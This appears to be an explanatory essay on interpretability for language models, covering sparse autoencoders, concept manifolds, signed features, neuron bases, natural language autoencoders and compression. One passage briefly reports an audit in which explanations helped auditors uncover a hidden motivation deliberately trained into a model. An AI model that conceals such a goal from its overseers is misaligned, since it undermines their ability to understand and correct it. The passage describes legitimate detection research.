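Alternatively, the dictionary can have seven units that each point at one day. A sparsity penalty favours this solution because only one unit is active at a time. Each unit also has a clear name, such as "Wednesday." But no single unit encodes that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. Strengthening the Wednesday unit also pushes the activation outwards from the circle instead of along it towards Thursday.

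*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first solution capture and the second tiling. It also describes an intermediate result, dilution, in which many overlapping units respond to parts of the manifold (a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle) and no small group of them can rebuild it.

The researchers first placed 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Top-k SAEs captured them best with about four active units. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as days, years and colours, they added units one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of units exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so these SAEs were in the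 diluted state.

Years show how this affects the names people give to units. Most of the SAEs had some units that each fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others that each fired on a particular decade. Someone who looked at only one unit might name it "years ending in 7," which would be accurate but wouldn't show that the model stores years along a continuous curve. The curves also affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. The day of the week can therefore be a variable in the model even if no single unit corresponds to it.

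There is a further reason why one direction may not be enough. In a network's last layer, a direction adds a fixed pattern to the logits, multiplied by its strength a. The ratio between the probabilities of two words is then

p(word 1) / p(word 2) = constant × exp(a(l₁ − l₂)),

where l₁ and l₂ are the direction's effects on the two words. As a grows, this ratio can only rise or only fall. But as the temperature goes from freezing to scorching, "mild" should first become more likely relative to "extreme" and then less likely. The network needs at least two directions for this, and each would be hard to name without the other.

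To find units that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fit a model of which units fire on the same inputs. With sᵢ equal to 1 if unit i is active and −1 otherwise, it is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each unit fires, and Jᵢⱼ accounts for whether units i and j fire together more or less often than the rest of the model predicts. Units for Monday and Tuesday almost never fire on the same word, so their J is strongly negative. This suggests that they belong to one concept.

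In a small test on nine units from three known concepts, this method separated the concepts well, while comparing the units' directions did not. The method also found a group that nobody had looked for, which seems to track the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping a workaround, because it works poorly on units that respond to several concepts.

### The shapes an encoder can pick out

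The encoder also limits which concepts can have their own unit. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common and lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. One unit can pick out the hot days and another the cold ones, but any unit that fires on all the mild days must also fire on all the cold days or all the hot days. Its precision for "mild" is therefore at most 0.5, and with a recall of 1, its F1 is at most 0.67.

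In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each kind of encoder assumes about concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Units in a top-k SAE compete to be active, which allows more flexible regions. However, the concepts must differ in direction, and each must require about the same number of active units.

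Experiments confirmed both limits. On clusters of points in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU units reached an F1 of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate, but no more than about 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-k SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when they had more active units than the concept had dimensions. Because a different encoder might have found the concept, a missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

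Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, whose units respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. Its best units reached an F1 of 1 for both concepts in the plane, for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for a few of ten classes of photographs. SpaDE is built on its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and the tests used only concepts that exclude each other. SpaDE can also split one concept into several units, which by the standard of Bhalla and colleagues tile the concept instead of capturing it. A perfect F1 for a name like "mild" therefore does not mean the SAE has found the variable "temperature."

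### Building a hierarchy into the dictionary

Some concepts are kinds of other concepts, which an ordinary dictionary treats as unrelated entries. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give each unit of a top-k SAE a small SAE of its own. The general unit might be "dog," and its sub-units the breeds. The reconstruction is

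x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼ dⱼ + sⱼ),

where j runs over the active general units, zⱼ dⱼ is the usual strength times direction, and sⱼ is the contribution of at most one sub-unit. A corgi is then "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

A sub-unit can be active only if its general unit is. This removes one cause of absorption, since switching off "dog" to reduce the number of active units would also switch off "corgi". On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than an ordinary one in a test with first letters, and it reconstructed the activations better. It also used more of the same features for a sentence and its translation. From the reported differences, English and French versions shared on average about 3.8 of their eight strongest features, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE.

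Many of the families look sensible. For example, one general unit responds to marriage in several languages and has sub-units for divorce and engagement. But the design forces every general unit to have sub-units, so their existence is not evidence that the language model organises its concepts this way. Muchane and colleagues also report that some features are hard to interpret.

### Opposite signs without opposite meanings

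An ordinary SAE needs two units to represent the opposite ends of one direction, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low." *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) allows a single unit to be positive, negative or zero. People may be inclined to give such a feature a name with two poles.

One feature fires positively in sentences about a campaign group for education reform and negatively in passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. The researchers selected it from the most strongly active features, and an AI assistant wrote the descriptions knowing which side was which. The researchers warn that such examples are not evidence that a feature's positive and negative sides generally have opposed meanings.

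They then ran a blinded audit of 150 features that fire with both signs, 25 from each of three places in two language models. For each side of a feature, two AI judges saw 12 passages without labels or strengths. The judges described each side and then decided how the two were related. As controls, they also judged sides taken from different features at random, features from another signed SAE, and pairs of units with nearly opposite directions from an ordinary gated SAE:

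| Material | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware feature | 64% |
| Sides of different features, paired at random | 65% |
| Two sides of a feature from another signed SAE | 59% |
| Nearly opposite units in a gated SAE | 63% |

The judges reached a consensus on 135 sign-aware features and found a coherent opposition in only 2 of them (1.5%). One of the two contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. The rate for random pairs was 0%, a difference well within chance.

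The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). When both sets of passages came from the same side of one feature, they saw a relation only 75% of the time. But they identified all four clear opposites included as a check, so they would probably have noticed if obvious oppositions had been common. A more basic problem was that only 36% of the features had two sides that both judges could interpret even partially.

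Pushing the same features in opposite directions had largely opposite effects on the output. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared the resulting changes in the log probabilities of all possible next words. Their score is 1 if the two changes have exactly opposite patterns and −1 if the patterns are the same. The signed features averaged 0.83. Random directions, with edits of the same size, scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the output similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite units from the gated SAE also scored below zero.

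A single signed feature can thus push the output in opposite directions even though the judges could not name opposite meanings for its two sides. Wieciech and colleagues think the training objective explains why. It rewards placing two things on one direction if they rarely occur together and the reconstruction stays good, and most things that rarely occur together are not opposites.

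## What a compressed representation explains

A single feature can pass every test of its label and its effects and still leave most of the network unexplained. A whole dictionary of features may not explain the rest, because a sparse dictionary is a short description of the activations in one layer. It can describe those activations accurately and still explain poorly how later layers turn them into an output.

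### Fifty attributes or thousands of animals

The difference is clear in a thought experiment from an online debate among researchers, in which a network draws whatever animal a request names. Its first thirty layers work out what to draw and store the result as fifty numbers, each representing an attribute such as size, furriness or tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone, so they have no variable for "giraffe."

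Someone now trains an SAE on the activations between the two halves, using requests for thousands of animals. The SAE will probably learn one unit per animal, because that way only one unit has to be active at a time. A larger dictionary might add a unit for "fat giraffe." The reconstruction is excellent, and every unit has an obvious name.

Then someone sets the fifty attributes by hand to the values for a unicorn, which never appeared in the data. The later layers draw a horse with a horn, because they apply the same rules to any combination of attributes. The SAE has no unicorn unit, and its closest unit is "horse," so the list of animals wrongly predicts a horse without a horn. A second active unit, such as "narwhal," could supply the horn, but it would also add the narwhal's other attributes.

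An ordinary swap would not have revealed the problem. Replacing the strength of the "giraffe" unit with that of the "elephant" unit makes the network draw an elephant, as expected from the list. Only a combination that is absent from the data can distinguish between the two accounts.

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that knowing the few variables that matter on a given input is already useful. Someone who wants to know why the network drew a long neck learns something true from "giraffe." Also, unlike the drawing network, a language model performs many tasks, but only a few at a time. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks with 50 variables each. A dictionary of 65,536 units has room for all 50,000 variables, but not for 1,000 separate cases per task, which would take a million units. The limited room then favours learning attributes, although the sparsity penalty still pushes towards cases. Which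 prevails may differ from task to task, and the diluted concepts that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B lie somewhere in between.

A forum post on whether the features a model learns are the same as those learned by SAEs proposes that a model's true features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full dataset. The list of animals fails this test because it depends on which animals people requested. The fifty attributes pass because the later layers' weights act on them directly.

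### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE splits an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so that x = x̂ + e. Adding e back after an edit, as Mueller and colleagues did, makes the test of a feature fair, but the output still depends on e, which nobody has described.

Some of this error may be hard to remove. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* separates the error into a linear part and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part is harder for SAEs to learn and raises the language model's loss in proportion to its size. Searching for a better code for each input increased explained variance but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error. If that part contains few undiscovered directions, as the paper suggests, a wider dictionary won't be enough to remove it.

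To see how much the error matters, one can leave it out and run the model on the reconstruction. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_removed − L_model).

Each L is a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. L_removed is the loss after deleting the layer's activations. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00, inserting the SAE raises it to 2.13, and deleting the activations raises it to 12.00. The SAE then recovers 98.7% of the loss. But if a similar model trained with a tenth of the computing power also has a loss of 2.13, inserting the SAE raises the loss as much as that reduction in training compute does.

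Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the second comparison is more honest. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was for a single layer, and tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs.

The best-documented case is an SAE with 16 million units that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 and described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that passing GPT-4's activations through the SAE reduces its performance to that of a model trained with roughly ten times less compute. That figure doesn't mean the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's variables, because later training improves performance less than early training does. The interpretability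 researcher Neel Nanda, replying to Bushnaq, guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the loss. They could be useful for finding a particular concept, but the lost performance may include the rare abilities that people most want explained.

Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still cites the 10% figure for GPT-4, and narrows the gap by adjusting the language model to fit the SAE, which then describes a slightly different model from the original. Neuronpedia now lists dictionaries for newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, but a listing doesn't show how much inserting the dictionary degrades the model's performance. Until someone expresses that loss in terms of training compute, the GPT-4 figure is old evidence about one SAE, and there is no good reason to assume that newer ones avoid the problem.

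### The network's own neurons

A network's own units already give a perfect reconstruction of its activations. The usual objection to using them is that they can't be interpreted, but Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this objection is based on a misreading of early evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

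Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures developed through sensible steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Cammarata warns that the percentages are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

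The companion paper has more exact tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks. They report three main results:

- Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%.
- Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text on which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
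- Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.

These results are impressive, but each has a limitation. If the loss is 2.00, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, nearly half the rise that was equivalent to losing 90% of the compute in the example above. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that is far too broad can still exclude it. The simulation covers strong firings, which are the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

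The sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The share was 7.8% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Even 320 neurons per layer, the number that Tigges and colleagues kept, would come to 12,800 per token in a model with 40 such layers. Each neuron may have a readable description, but 12,800 descriptions are too many for a short explanation of one word.

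Narrow tasks need far fewer units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement to about 100 neurons. They also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

Researchers outside Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, have found further support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote a certain Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts.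 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that, in practical tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Even if a language model's neurons are clean, its residual stream could still contain superposition. The residual stream is a shared vector that carries most of the model's information between layers, and each layer adds its results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Many SAEs are applied to the residual stream.

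In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, and good results on ordinary text may not carry over to those situations.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if customers believe that networks are easy to interpret. But it has moved away from its earlier approach. Its *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes a preview built on SAEs, which the company deprecated in February 2026.

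### Text as the bottleneck

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another alternative, which uses ordinary sentences as the bottleneck instead of the list of units. One copy of Claude, the company's language model, receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. A second copy reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

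This reward does not measure whether the explanation is true. If the first copy wrote "rabbit" for activations about foxes and "fox" for activations about rabbits, and the second copy had learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as good but the explanations would be false. Both copies start from a model that uses these words normally, so a complete swap is unlikely, but smaller errors do occur. One explanation mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which was not in the text.

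Still, the explanations contain useful information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that they became more informative during training, although the training optimised only reconstruction. Anthropic also tested them on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors who could read the explanations identified the motivation 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data that instilled it, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

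Anthropic reads the explanations for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which is easy to check against the text. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

Even a true explanation of this kind describes what an activation contains, not how later layers use it. When Claude was completing a couplet, the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before Claude wrote the rhyme. To test whether this content affects the rhyme, researchers could change "rabbit" to another word in the explanation, rebuild the activation from the edited text, put the new activation into the model and see whether the rhyme changes.

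### Whether compression is enough for understanding

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's claim that "comprehension is compression." If Chaitin were right, compressing activations well with a dictionary would count as understanding them. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws, with a stenographer, who could have shortened the same records by rewriting them in shorthand without learning anything about the planets.

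They measure compression by the total length

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to store a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to store the data D once one has the model. The animal example shows how badly this total can mislead. Suppose there are 4,096 animals, all drawings of one animal use the same attributes, and each of the fifty attributes takes 8 bits. Picking an animal from the list takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. For one million drawings, the lengths are:

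| Description of the activations | Model | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 1.6 million bits | 12 million bits | 13.6 million bits |
| Fifty attributes | almost none | 400 million bits | 400 million bits |

The list is shorter by a factor of 29, although the later layers don't use it. It can be this short because people ask for the same animals again and again.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression always reflects some structure, and that we have to ask what has that structure. On their account, understanding a domain means having a model of how its parts are related, which makes both prediction and compression possible. One sign of such a model is the ability to answer what-if questions, which the list fails to do when someone sets the attributes to those of a unicorn.

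A smaller vocabulary can be harder to use. Logicians can define every standard connective from a single one, written ↑ and meaning "not both," but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). The same trade-off applies to feature dictionaries, where having fewer features may make the code for each activation longer.

Queloz and Beckmann suggest that human understanding tends towards a few simple principles, partly because people have to demonstrate it and teach it to each other. Training a network to predict accurately does not create this pressure towards simplicity. They call the likely result opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. If they are right, a correct account of a whole language model might be too long for anyone to use, whichever units it is written in.

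### A worked report on one feature

Imagine unit 2,310 of an SAE with 32,768 units, trained on a middle layer of a language model. Its 20 strongest activations all come from storm warnings, and at first that is all one may write. Further checks allow stronger statements:

| Check | After a pass, one may write | After a failure, one may write |
|---|---|---|
| Predict firing on new texts, including weak firings and near misses | "It fires on storm warnings," with precision and recall | "Its strongest firings come from storm warnings" |
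| Compare with null baselines | "Training contributed to this match" | "Baselines match the concept equally well" |
| Retrain with other seeds | "It returns in most runs" | "It appeared in this run" |
| Retrain with other sizes | "It persists across these sizes" | "It is a unit of this dictionary" |
| Ablate it, with the error added back, against matched units | "It contributes to this output on these texts" | "Removing it alone had no clear effect" |
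| Swap its value between inputs | "It changes this output as predicted" | "Its effect is not yet predictable" |
| Test combinations absent from the data | "The prediction extends to these new cases" | "The prediction holds only for familiar cases" |
| Run the task without the error term | "The dictionary preserves most of the performance on this task" | "The task depends on something the dictionary omits" |

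The baselines are those Korznikov and colleagues recommend, plus a network with random weights. The results of Paulo and Belrose motivate the seed check, and those of Leask and colleagues motivate the size check. A report of a failed ablation should also include how often the unit fired.

Suppose the unit passes most of these checks but splits in a larger dictionary, fails on new combinations and belongs to an SAE with a large error. A fair report, with invented numbers, would be:

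Unit 2,310 fires on storm warnings in English news with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80. Its F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.45 for the best baseline. It reappeared in nine of ten training runs, but split into units for hurricanes and hail in a dictionary of 131,072 units. The odds that the model advises people to take shelter fell by 33% when the unit was ablated, compared with 3% for matched units. Swapping the unit's value between news reports had the predicted effect in 82 of 100 cases, but in only 31 of 100 reports about storms on other planets. The unit is therefore a model variable for shelter advice in ordinary news reports, and "storm warning" is a reasonable name for it there. The dictionary does not fully explain how the model produces the advice, because the model's accuracy on this task fell from 90% to 60% without the SAE's error term. These tests did not examine whether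 the unit tracks real storms.
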